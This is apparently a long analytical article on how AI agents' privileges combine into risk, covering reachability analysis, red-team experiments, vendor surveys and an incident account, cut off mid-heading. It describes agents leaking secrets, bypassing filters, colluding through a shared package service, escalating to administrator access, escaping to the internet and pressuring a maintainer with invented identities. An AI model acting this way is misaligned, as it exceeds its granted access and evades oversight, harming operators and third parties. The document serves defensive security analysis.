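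Neither rule covers an agent that does harm without an attacker. Suppose the maintenance agent holds only a live key that can delete the customer database and its backups, and reads only trusted text. It passes the trifecta test because it has private data but no untrusted content, and it passes Meta's rule because it has B and C but not A. It could still destroy everything the key covers, whether by one mistaken command or on its own initiative.

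Meta's example of a coding agent has this configuration. It can run code across internal infrastructure and access and change some production systems, and its developers want to minimize human intervention. The rule permits this once they have filtered out untrustworthy input. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. But a developer who remembers only the three letters could easily treat passing the rule as permission to run the agent unattended.

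The rules also count properties without grading how dangerous they are. A key that can read one table of customer names and an administrator key to every production system both count as B. Replacing the administrator key with the narrower one would greatly reduce the possible loss but leave the score unchanged. Root access, the privileged container and the toolchain may not affect the score, even though the container could give the agent other programs' keys.

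Chromium's developers grade privilege, ranking the operating system's kernel above the main browser process, and that process above sandboxed ones. Willison makes a similar distinction when he recommends that any keys a coding agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The agent may still have all three parts of the trifecta, but someone who steals its keys gains much less.

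One commenter on Hacker News proposed replacing yes-or-no properties with scores for how sensitive the data is and how trustworthy the inputs are. Scores would distinguish the two keys, but someone would have to set the scores and justify the threshold. The scheme would still miss the mistaken deletion unless it also scored what the agent can destroy.

### The defence of a simple rule

The best argument for these rules is that people will use them. Willison has spent years explaining prompt injection to developers and reports that the trifecta has worked better than anything else. When a commenter asked what Meta's rule added to existing methods of tracking untrusted data, Willison defended it purely as a way to help people understand the problem.

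A quick rule could catch more dangerous set-ups than a full analysis if many more teams used it. To take invented numbers, if nine teams in ten apply a rule that catches half of their dangerous set-ups, they catch 45% of the total. If one team in ten does a full analysis that catches all of its dangerous set-ups, it catches 10%. Nobody has measured the real proportions, and the comparison would change if teams used the quick rule as an excuse to skip an analysis they would otherwise have done. One security practitioner in the Hacker News discussion worried about this, having seen managers change a whole approach to security because of one appealing sentence.

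Many suppliers instead offer to filter out hostile text, but this has done badly against attackers who adapt. Willison discusses *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their methods along the way. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. Willison concluded that Meta's rule was the best practical advice available while no reliable defence existed.

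Software or a reviewer can also enforce a simple rule. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that never lets an agent have permission to read a database and to send external email or web requests at the same time. If a task seems to call for both, the filter removes the sending permission. Because the ban applies whether or not the agent reads untrusted text, it also prevents some accidental leaks.

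Chromium's developers admit that some existing code breaks their rule, including a network component in what they call "the doom zone", and that enforcing the rule has kept features from shipping. Agent developers will face the same pressure to make exceptions, since many of the most useful tasks need all three properties.

A developer can use either rule safely by stopping if an agent fails it and, if the agent passes, checking whether any single credential could destroy something the company can't restore. The maintenance agent holds such a credential.

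## Working out what a set of privileges can reach

A developer who checks the maintenance agent's credentials one at a time will find that its live key can destroy the customer database, but would miss a second route to it. With root access in a privileged container, the agent can take over the build server and use a production key that another program keeps there. An analyst can find such routes mechanically by listing what each privilege gives the agent and following the consequences until nothing new appears.

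### Facts, rules and closure

The method has four steps:

1. List the agent's privileges as *facts*.
2. Write *rules* of the form "A and B give C", where C is either a further privilege, such as control of a server, or an outcome.
3. Apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the results to the facts, and repeat until nothing new appears.
4. For each outcome, find the minimal dangerous combinations, the starting sets that produce it with no member to spare.

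The facts present at the end of step 3 are the agent's *combined reach*, everything its privileges make possible. Mathematicians call this the *closure* of the starting set. If A is the starting set and Cᵢ the set of facts after round i, then

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {q : some rule gives q and all its conditions are in Cᵢ}

Every round either adds a fact or ends the process, so a model with twelve possible facts needs at most twelve rounds. Spera gives a faster version that counts the unmet conditions for each rule. When a fact becomes true, the algorithm lowers the count for every rule that uses it, and a rule takes effect when its count reaches zero. With n facts, m rules and at most k conditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to n + mk.

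Analysts don't have to write this software themselves, because *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that the calculation is equivalent to running a program in the simplest form of Datalog, a long-established language for querying databases. The list of rules that took effect also serves as evidence, so a reviewer who doubts that the agent can leak customer records can check the list step by step without repeating the search.

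Rules with several conditions seem to be common. Spera found that in 42.6% of 900 records of agents using several tools, at least one step needed two or more capabilities at once. The records covered ordinary tasks rather than attacks. Their source is unclear, because one paper attributes the figure to public benchmarks and the other to a telecoms deployment.

### A leak rule that depends on time

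The leak rule of Lu and colleagues has the same form: permission to read a sensitive file and permission to send data out together give a leak. Because it ignores what the agent has actually done, an operator who relied on it would have to forbid either all sensitive files or all outbound sockets (a socket is one end of a network connection). Lu and colleagues consider that too restrictive, and add time to the rule:

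Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(s, Agent))

Here f is the file, s is an outbound socket, P(f, Agent, t) is the set of permissions the agent uses on f at time t, □ means "at every later moment" and ¬ means "not". Once the agent has read the file, it can no longer write to the socket. The maintenance agent could send a request to an outside service at midnight and read customer records at one o'clock, but it could not send anything out at two.

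The rule may close the socket sooner than the operator would like. If the cloud key is in an environment variable and counts as sensitive, the agent would lose outside access the first time it ran a command that displays its settings. Lu and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent use a credential without reading its contents. The rule also covers only sockets, so a public repository would need a separate rule.

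*ChainCaps*, a proposed control for agents that combine tools, attaches the restriction to the data instead. Each piece of data carries limits on where it may go, and when a tool combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could:

allowed(result) = allowed(first input) ∩ allowed(second input)

A summary of a confidential document therefore stays inside the company, but the agent can still send out unrelated text. It is hard to tell which inputs shaped a given output, because a language model processes everything in its context together.

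An analyst can reasonably start with the version that ignores time. If it finds no leak and its rules are complete, no order of actions can cause one. If it finds a leak, a control that depends on time may still prevent it.

### The maintenance agent as a set of rules

The following model is invented and deliberately small. It uses R for root access, W for write tokens, E for open egress, K for live keys, P for the privileged container and T for the full toolchain. H stands for control of the host and D for access to production data.

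| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| R and P give H | Root in a privileged container can take over the host. |
| K gives D | The live key opens the customer database. |
| H gives D | Another program on the build server holds a production key. |
| D gives destruction | The access extends to deleting the database and its backups. |
| D and E give disclosure | The agent can send records to any address. |
| D and W give disclosure | One of the repositories is public. |
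| T and W give a tampered release | The agent needs the tools to prepare a change that still builds and passes the tests. |
| T and H give a tampered release | The agent can alter software that the host compiles. |
| E, T and D give copies elsewhere | The agent needs a connection, tools to set up the program, and account details found in the production data. |

Under the model's assumptions, the agent can always reach the cloud service and the code host, even without open egress. R and P are also separate, so an agent that lacks root in a privileged container does not get access to the host.

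Replacing H and D with the privileges that produce them gives every minimal dangerous combination. Letters written together mean "and":

H = RP

D = K or H = K or RP

destruction = D = K or RP

disclosure = D and (E or W) = KE or KW or RPE or RPW

tampered release = T and (W or H) = WT or RPT

copies elsewhere = ETD = ETK or ETRP

| Outcome | Minimal dangerous combinations | Subsets of the six privileges that allow it |
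|---|---|---|
| Destruction of production data | K, RP | 40 |
| Disclosure of customer data | KE, KW, RPE, RPW | 30 |
| Tampered release | WT, RPT | 20 |
| Copies of the agent elsewhere | ETK, ETRP | 10 |

That makes ten combinations. The last column adds up to more than 64, the number of subsets of six privileges (including the empty one), because some subsets allow several outcomes. A subset is safe, meaning it allows no outcome, only if it lacks K, at least one of R and P, and at least one of W and T. That leaves three choices for R and P (neither, R alone or P alone), three for W and T, and two for E, so 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 subsets are safe and the other 46 are not. The largest safe subsets have three members, such as R, W and E, so any four of the six privileges allow at least one outcome.

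Closing egress alone eliminates the four combinations that contain E, which rules out the copies elsewhere. The other six remain: K, RP, KW, RPW, WT and RPT. The agent could still use its other five privileges to destroy the database, publish customer records through the repository or ship tampered software. No single privilege appears in all ten combinations, so removing any one of them leaves some outcome possible.

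The 46 subsets are 72% of the total, but this doesn't mean there is a 72% chance of harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar expressions for a hidden compromise spread across many agents, and likewise warns that they are not products of probabilities. The expressions show what has to be true for an attack to work and don't estimate how likely it is.

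### Superadditive risk

The example also shows why separate reviews underestimate risk. Risk is *superadditive* when two sets of privileges carry more risk together than the sum of their separate risks:

v(A ∪ B) > v(A) + v(B)

Here A and B share no privileges, and v is any measure of risk, such as the largest possible loss. *Unsafe Only in Combination* applies the term to untrusted text, private data and outbound tools, the three parts of the lethal trifecta.

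The simplest measure for the maintenance agent is the number of outcomes a set of privileges allows. E allows none and K allows one, but together they allow two. Reviewing all six privileges separately would find only one outcome, although together they allow four. Checking every pair would be better, but it would still miss the copies elsewhere, which need at least three privileges.

Combining privileges doesn't always add risk in this sense. K alone allows destruction, as do R and P together, and all three combined still allow only destruction. However, giving root access and a privileged container to an agent that already holds the key makes a difference that a reviewer might miss, because taking away the key would no longer protect the database.

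### When reach can be computed

The calculation works because the model has a fixed list of facts and no rule removes one. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that the problem can become unsolvable without these restrictions. They modelled access as a table with a row for each *subject* (such as a running program) and a column for each *object* (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For example, a file's owner may give someone else the right to read it. Commands may also create or destroy subjects and objects. Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

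They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. They represent a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the table. Each subject stands for one square of the machine's tape, and the rights stand for the symbols on it. Commands imitate the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the tape needs another square, and a certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can always tell whether a Turing machine will reach that state, none can always tell whether the right will leak.

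Despite this result, Harrison and colleagues stressed that an analyst may still be able to prove a particular system safe. They also showed that the problem becomes solvable if no command can create anything, though the calculation probably takes exponential time in the worst case. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) reports that later researchers found ambiguities in the original definitions and errors in several widely circulated proofs about the model. It still describes the safety problem as ranging from very hard to unsolvable, depending on how one states it.

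If agents can start sub-agents, open containers or issue tokens, the analysis must again account for things that don't exist yet. An analyst can keep the list of facts finite by treating all possible sub-agents as one agent that holds everything any of them could hold. This may overstate what the sub-agents can do but won't understate it.

Harrison and colleagues also advised leaving trusted subjects out of the calculation. An engineer who can issue any key could give the maintenance agent access to everything, so including her would make every outcome reachable. Leaving her out assumes that the agent can't persuade her to help. That assumption should be re-examined if the agent can send her messages, since an agent in the AI Security Institute's tests used invented identities to pressure a maintainer.

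Researchers developed the *take-grant model* in response to the negative result. It represents access as a graph and fixes the rules in advance. The *take* rule lets a subject acquire rights held by something it has a "take" right over, and the *grant* rule lets a subject pass on rights it holds. Two other rules let subjects create objects and remove rights. Checking whether a right can spread then takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create any number of new objects.

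The maintenance agent's route through the host is an example of taking, because an agent that controls the host can take whatever keys the programs there hold. A reviewer who checks only the agent's own permissions could easily miss this route. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, and that informal arguments often miss what an attacker could exploit.

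### Attack graphs and privileges that are never lost

Network security researchers face a similar problem when an intruder can use one compromised machine to attack the next, and they use *attack graphs* to show how such steps combine. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, lists three inputs for generating an attack graph automatically: templates of possible attacks, a description of the system and a profile of the attacker. For an AI agent, these correspond to the rules, the inventory of privileges and the assumed level of capability.

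Early attack graphs became too large because they recorded every state the whole network could be in. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a test with only five machines and eight kinds of attack step, where the analysis took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes. The paper's own method would need at most 229 nodes for the same case, because it records each fact about the network once instead of every combination of facts.

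The saving depends on *monotonicity*, the assumption that no step an attacker takes makes another step impossible. The attacker then never loses a privilege, so the order of the steps doesn't matter, and the work of analysing a network grows polynomially with its size instead of exponentially. Ammann and colleagues admit that real attacks sometimes violate this assumption, for example when forwarding traffic through a machine uses up its only free port. They argue that a clever attacker could usually get round this by switching the port between uses. They leave out cases in which defenders notice the intruder and intervene.

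The monotonicity assumption is clearly false in some cases for the maintenance agent. Keys expire, operators cut off connections, and the time-dependent rule of Lu and colleagues takes a privilege away. Ignoring these losses can only overstate what the agent can reach, so the assumption suits a worst-case analysis. However, it causes false alarms, including false alarms about leaks that a time-dependent control would have stopped.

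Monotonicity also means that adding a privilege can never make the agent safer. The method therefore can't include the benefit of access that can limit damage, such as permission to restore a backup. An analyst has to account for that benefit when defining the outcome, for instance by counting a database as destroyed only if the backups are gone too.

### Cheap steps and expensive ones

| Task | How the work grows |
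|---|---|
| Find everything one set of privileges can reach | In proportion to the facts and the total number of conditions in the rules |
| Check that a given combination is minimal | One calculation for the whole set and one for each member removed |
| Find one minimal combination | At most one calculation per privilege, after the first |
| Find the attack with the fewest steps | NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case |
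| List every minimal combination | Exponentially in the worst case |
| Check every subset | Doubles with each added privilege |

An analyst can find one minimal combination by starting with all six privileges and removing them one at a time, putting back any whose removal prevents the outcome. Suppose the outcome is disclosure and the analyst tries removing R, P, W, T, E and K in that order. Disclosure is still possible without R, P, W and T, but removing either E or K then prevents it, so the minimal combination is KE. Removing K first would have led to a different combination, such as RPE or RPW.

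A set is minimal if it stops working when any member is removed, so a minimal set need not be the smallest. RPE has three members and KE has two, but both are minimal. Ammann and colleagues describe a quick way to find a minimal attack, but finding the attack with the fewest steps is NP-complete.

The number of minimal combinations can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Disclosure has two requirements, access to the data and a way to send it out, and the agent can meet each in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. An outcome with ten independent requirements, each with two ways to meet it, would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Checking every subset of privileges also becomes impractical, since six privileges need only 64 calculations, but 20 need about a million and 40 about a trillion.

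Inventories often contain several items that give the same access, so grouping them can reduce the number of privileges to consider. The analyst also only has to list the combinations once for a given set of rules. When someone requests another privilege, a program can check whether the agent's new set contains any combination on the list.

### Missing rules and shared services

A correct calculation can still give the wrong answer if a rule is missing or false. The table shows what happens when the analyst adds one rule to the original model. In the last column, the agent keeps its other five privileges.

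| Rule added | When it would be true | Subsets that allow some outcome | Outcomes left after closing egress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original model | 46 | 3 |
| W alone gives a tampered release | A pipeline builds and ships changes without adequate tests or review | 52 | 3 |
| H gives E | The network limits are set on the host | 46 | 4 |
| The build cache gives E | A job with internet access sends out what the agent puts in the cache | 46 | 4 |

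The count stays at 46 when the analyst adds the rule "H gives E" or the build cache rule, because the extra routes help only subsets that already allowed some outcome. The extra routes become apparent when the operator closes egress, because all four outcomes remain possible. Testing a planned change can therefore reveal weaknesses that do not change the total count.

A false rule makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. If no other program on the build server holds a production key, then H doesn't give D, and four of the ten combinations disappear: RP, RPE, RPW and ETRP. Checking which programs hold keys could therefore keep the company from guarding against a danger that doesn't exist.

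Unknown vulnerabilities are harder to handle because nobody can write a specific rule for a flaw that nobody has found. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, a program that builds attack graphs from facts and rules, to applications made of AI agents. One of its rules marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if the agent takes outside input, its model has a certain weakness to malicious links, and nothing cleans the input first. If nobody has recorded that weakness for the model, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent may look safer than it is. A worst-case analysis would drop the weakness condition and treat every model as vulnerable.

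Shared services can create routes that reviews of each system miss. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) studies this problem in networks of computers that inspectors have approved separately. An opponent may be able to move secret data through a chain of these computers without defeating any computer rated strong enough to prevent that transfer. Detection time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links, so the check takes little computation, but someone still has to find all the links.

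Several agents can pool their privileges in a similar way. Suppose one agent holds a write token, another holds a full toolchain, and both use the same storage. Neither can ship tampered software alone, but the second could prepare a change for the first to submit. Spera shows that agents that can use one another's capabilities can reach a forbidden result exactly when their combined capabilities contain a minimal dangerous combination. An analyst should therefore consider the two agents together, even if different teams run them.

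### Assuming a component has failed

An analyst can account for some unknown vulnerabilities without describing them, by assuming that a chosen component has failed and rerunning the calculation. *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019) takes a similar approach, treating an attacker as the set of components they control. An attacker who gains another component can still do everything they could before, so the analyst only needs to look for the smallest successful sets.

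In the maintenance agent's model, the analyst can represent a failure of host isolation by adding H to the starting facts. The calculation is the same whether the failure comes from a kernel flaw, a configuration mistake or something else. Adding D represents a failure of the permission check on production data. The table shows the effect of both assumptions on the largest subsets that were safe in the original model.

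| Privileges held | If host isolation fails | If the production data check fails |
|---|---|---|
| E and W, with either R or P | Destruction and disclosure | Destruction and disclosure |
| E and T, with either R or P | All four outcomes | Destruction, disclosure and copies elsewhere |

Both kinds of subset are safe while every barrier holds, but a single barrier failure does more harm if the agent has a toolchain than if it has a write token. An analyst who ran only the original calculation would have rated both the same.

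The number of calculations grows quickly if several components may fail together. Ten trusted components can fail singly in 10 ways and in pairs in 45 ways, and they form 1,023 possible groups of one or more. Monotonicity saves some of this work, because if one failure allows an outcome, any larger group that includes it does too.

Recomputing doesn't add a rule that the analyst forgot. The maintenance agent's host is a build server, which already has compilers, so an agent that controls the host doesn't need its own toolchain. The original rules leave this out. With the rule "H gives T" added, a failure of host isolation also allows all four outcomes in the first row of the table.

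## Experiments on combined risk

A calculation like the one for the maintenance agent shows which outcomes a set of privileges allows, but not whether real agents combine their privileges to reach those outcomes, or how often tools that passed separate reviews make them possible together. Several groups ran experiments on these questions in 2026, mostly with a few scenarios they had built themselves.

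### Taking one privilege away

Goel ran the GPT-5.1 agent ten times in each scenario without a defence, then ten more times with one defence added. The agent could read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a build pipeline. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret it didn't need.

| Scenario | Added defence | Unsafe runs, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
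|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a shell where file tools would do | A list of permitted tools | 4 and 0 | 7 and 6 |
| Repository files contain hostile instructions | A content filter | 9 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Clearing the secrets from the environment | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

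The third scenario is the most relevant to combined risk. The defence removed the secrets rather than any tool, and the agent went from leaking them in every run to leaking none. This fits the rule that a leak needs both something to steal and a way to send it. Goel did not run the opposite test, with the secrets in place and the network closed, so the experiment tests only one of the two conditions.

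The content filter did worst. It added about 54 minutes of running time because the agent kept trying to get around the filtered text. The fall from nine unsafe runs to five might be luck, since a difference at least that large would appear about one time in seven if the filter had no effect. The results with no unsafe runs are also less conclusive than they look, because ten clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that misbehaves in up to 26% of runs. Goel presents the experiment, which used one model and synthetic scenarios, as an illustration and does not claim that the rates apply to production systems.

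*Unsafe Only in Combination* takes a more systematic approach. Its researchers turned tests from existing benchmarks into matched variants, so that they could estimate how much of the danger comes from capabilities acting together. For untrusted text (U), private data (S) and an outbound tool (O), there are eight possible versions of a test, from none of the three to all of them. If v is the rate at which attacks succeed, the usual statistical measure of a three-way interaction is

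I = v(USO) − v(US) − v(UO) − v(SO) + v(U) + v(S) + v(O) − v(none)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks succeed in 30% of runs with all three capabilities, in 2% with each pair, and never with fewer. Then I is 30 − (3 × 2) = 24 percentage points, and someone who tested only pairs would miss most of the risk. If I were close to zero, the single capabilities and the pairs would account for the result with all three.

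The researchers also built a defence that assigns a weight to each dangerous combination and makes the smallest change to an unsafe tool call that breaks the combination. In tests from three benchmarks, it reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. This improvement may not hold against an attacker who studies the defence first, as *The Attacker Moves Second* showed for other defences.

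### Add-ons that are safe separately

*When Safe Skills Collide* measured how common risky combinations are on ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons, called skills, for the OpenClaw platform. The researchers collected 1,520 skills and searched their descriptions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, handling credentials and sending data out. They then defined ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities. On their own, 869 skills matched a pattern. The other 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, and in 47,075 of those (22%), the two skills together matched a pattern. Of these flagged pairs, 72% combined file reading with an outbound connection.

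Most of the flags were false alarms. The search could count a mention of a capability as the capability itself, so a note saying a skill needed no API keys might count as handling credentials. To estimate how many flags were real, the researchers sampled 200 cases, each a pair matched to one pattern, with 20 cases per pattern. Two language models judged every case, and then a person judged it after seeing both verdicts. After weighting for how common each pattern was, the researchers estimated that 18% of the flagged cases were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%.

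That figure depends heavily on one auditor's judgment. The two models gave the same answer in 159 cases, and the auditor agreed with them every time, which could mean that the models were right or that their answers influenced the auditor. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a second audit by someone who can't see the models' answers.

They also project that about 4% of all the pairs are risky, assuming that a pair matching several patterns is a real risk under either all of them or none. Even this small percentage can affect many users. Someone who installs 20 randomly selected skills has 190 pairs, and about eight of them would be risky at that rate.

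In a separate test, the researchers asked models to carry out one of the forbidden patterns, downloading a program and then running it. Each Claude model had nine trials. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight and refused in the other, and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. The researchers then gave the same request to six models from other companies, changing only the installed skills. These models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that matched the pattern, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair.

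The dangerous pair therefore didn't make these models more willing. But the test could not have shown whether it made an agent more able to do harm, because no trial compared an agent that had the capabilities with one that lacked them. The Claude models already had a shell, which is enough to download and run a program, and the other six had no working tools. The control did show that a model's reaction to a request is poor evidence of what a set of skills lets an agent do, since reactions ranged from full compliance to refusal while the skills stayed the same.

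### Counting forbidden combinations of rules

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) counted combinations of rules instead of attacks in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. They described 32 tools with 16 policies. Each policy states how sensitive the tool's data is, whether that data may leave the organisation and where in the network the tool may run. Before a session starts, their software merges the policies of all the requested tools, keeps the strictest term of each kind, and rejects the set if the terms conflict.

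| Mode | Policy pairs rejected (of 120) | Policy triples rejected (of 560) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Looser: tools may mix, but sensitive data can't reach an outbound tool | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages measure how restrictive the software is, not how often agents do harm. Schneider and colleagues point out that the percentages depend on how the policies in this catalogue happen to be spread across sensitivity levels. In strict mode, 91 of the 95 rejected pairs failed only because the two policies had different levels.

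Every triple the software rejected contained a pair it also rejected, so the higher figures for triples are not evidence of danger that appears only when three tools are combined. In strict mode the software allowed 25 triples, exactly the number whose three pairs it also allowed, and the same holds for the 221 triples allowed in the looser mode. A check on pairs would therefore have caught every rejected triple. Schneider and colleagues give a hypothetical exception in which any two of three tools share a part of the network where they may run, but no part allows all three. The maintenance agent does need checks on larger combinations, because copying itself elsewhere takes at least three privileges.

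A cited study by other researchers gives stronger evidence that combinations matter. They searched automatically for flaws in 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Of the 365 confirmed flaws, 302 (83%) appeared only when an agent used several tools, so testing each tool separately would have missed them. However, this proportion doesn't show that a given pair of tools is more dangerous than a given tool. An application with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs, so a search has many more chances to find a flaw in a pair.

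### Checks on single steps

Many defences inspect an agent's work one step at a time. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested such checks in a simulated company system where one model divides a request into three subtasks for other agents. In 10 of 14 scenarios, the whole plan broke company policy even though every subtask had passed the filters that could block it. One plan retrieved customer accounts, reformatted them and published them to an outside reporting service.

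The individual steps were not all clearly harmless. Another filter, which Ahad and colleagues ran only for information, flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, though it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones. A language model asked to look for violations in single steps reported at least one in each of the 14 scenarios. Weak filters therefore explain part of the result, and a better check on each step might have stopped some of the plans. The researchers also report that their own check on whole plans, combined with rules about data flow, detected all ten violations. However, a plan counted as a violation only if the plan check had already flagged it, so the combined check could not have missed any.

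Schneider and colleagues cite a larger test of the same weakness, in which each prompt in a series had a harmfulness of less than 2%, but the complete series succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a control that examines the sequence. It permits a database query and an update to a GitHub project separately, but refuses the update when database records would flow into it.

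### Averages and the weakest tool

Controls on sequences depend on correct descriptions of each tool. *ChainCaps*, which limits where each piece of data may go, relies on a description of what every tool may read and where its output may be sent. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, reports that on 82 tasks *ChainCaps* reduced attack success from between 25% and 68% to at most 4.8%, while agents still completed at least 96% of legitimate tasks. It blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but with careless descriptions it blocked only 27% of attacks and stopped half of the legitimate work.

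Karunanithi asked what such errors mean for an agent with many tools. Suppose each of M confidential data sources has an 8% chance of a description that wrongly lets its data out. The control then blocks 92% of attacks on average, however many sources there are. But one wrong description is enough for a leak, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.08)ᴹ

In simulated tool sets where 30% of the tools were confidential sources, the share of sets with at least one open route rose from 22% for sets of 10 tools to 99% for sets of 200. The average stayed at 92% throughout, so a buyer who compared only that figure could not have distinguished the 10-tool sets from the 200-tool sets.

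The formula assumes independent errors, which Karunanithi found unrealistic. When 15 language models wrote descriptions, a model that made one source too permissive tended to do the same to others. With errors clustered this way, a set of 200 tools behaved as if it contained about 5 independent decisions instead of 60, and had an open route 35% of the time. Clustering made an open route less likely, but each failure exposed about 14 sources on average instead of 5.

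On 114 real tools from four open-source servers, the models' descriptions blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 models left at least one attack route open. Clear rules helped the strongest models considerably. In a separate exercise, three advanced models were too permissive in 27 of 57 decisions when given only a tool's description, and in none of 57 when also given the organisation's policy.

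Karunanithi counts a route as open if the control would allow it, whether or not an attacker would ever find it, so this experiment is the closest of these to a worst-case analysis. It still covers only one kind of error, a confidential source with permission to send data out, and assumes that nobody has tampered with the tools or the control.

The success rates in the other experiments aren't upper limits on harm, because they average over runs and leave out the size of the loss. In Goel's experiment, a run that leaked a secret counted once, whether the secret opened an empty test account or the company's whole production system. An operator needs the inventory to tell those cases apart.

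### Exposures in deployed agents

Figures from companies' own systems come mainly from vendors, who benefit when the risks look large. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes a 2026 report by the vendor Arrakis Security on thousands of agents that its customers ran over 12 weeks. Arrakis recorded at least one exposure in 82% of the agents, and two or more kinds of exposure in 46% of those (about 38% of the total). The kinds included excessive permissions, gaps in the inspection of outgoing data, and unsecured triggers, which let someone start an agent without proving their identity.

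The 82% may be largely due to one missing control, verified protection against data loss. Seventy percent of the agents connected to a sensitive service, and nearly all of those lacked this protection on that connection. Customers of a security company may also differ from other businesses.

Some pairs of exposures on one agent can clearly be dangerous together, though not every pair is. Arrakis found unsecured triggers on 22.9% of agents. If such an agent also has excessive permissions, an outsider who starts it may be able to use them. Dormant agents can pose the same risk. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access, and outsiders could start roughly a quarter of these dormant agents.

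A second survey, described in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), rated products instead of installations. Its researchers scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how exposed they are, how much damage they could do and how well their controls work. They found that an attacker could take over nearly all of them with a single hostile document, and that the lethal trifecta is the default. Help Net Security calls the researchers independent, but their report appears on the website of a security vendor, Adversa AI.

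Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* argues that every connector added to an agent increases the damage the agent could do. This is sound as a general warning, but counting connectors would be a poor way to measure risk. In the maintenance agent's model, adding a toolchain to an agent that holds only the live key allows no new outcome, while adding a write token lets it publish customer records.

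## Incidents in which privileges combined

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face by using one privilege to gain the next. Their target was a real company, whereas agents in experiments act on systems that researchers built for the purpose. Accounts published by OpenAI, Hugging Face and an independent team show which privileges the agents held at each stage and what each one added.

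### What the agents held at the start

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and attack flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages. The containers had no direct internet connection, so they fetched software through a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many agents shared the same Artifactory credential by design.

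The agents had a full toolchain, and the shared credential let them write to the package service, which could contact the internet. Of the six privileges, they had appeared to hold little besides the toolchain.

The test gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to succeed. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym says that some tasks may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

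### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began in training runs two months earlier. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It left a file on the package service while trying, unsuccessfully, to get internet access through it. On 12 May an agent that lacked a different file left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and answered them, and the package service became a message board where agents that were supposed to work separately could share what they had. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential already allowed reading and writing.

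On 26 May some agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package service. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and saw agents using the internet without permission. Other agents, which could read the web through a controlled cache, found six Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed. These agents used the credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and then run a small relay program there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but both incidents combined a route to outside systems with other people's credentials.

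On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used the shared credential to get an administrator's credential for the package service. This let them create accounts and, within days, run their own commands on the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this decision and the May observations among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

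Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package service. An investigation then found an unauthorised user and signs that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the functions the agents had abused. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. The repairs addressed the compromised service, but the agents could still share what they discovered if they found another place to write.

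### The route out

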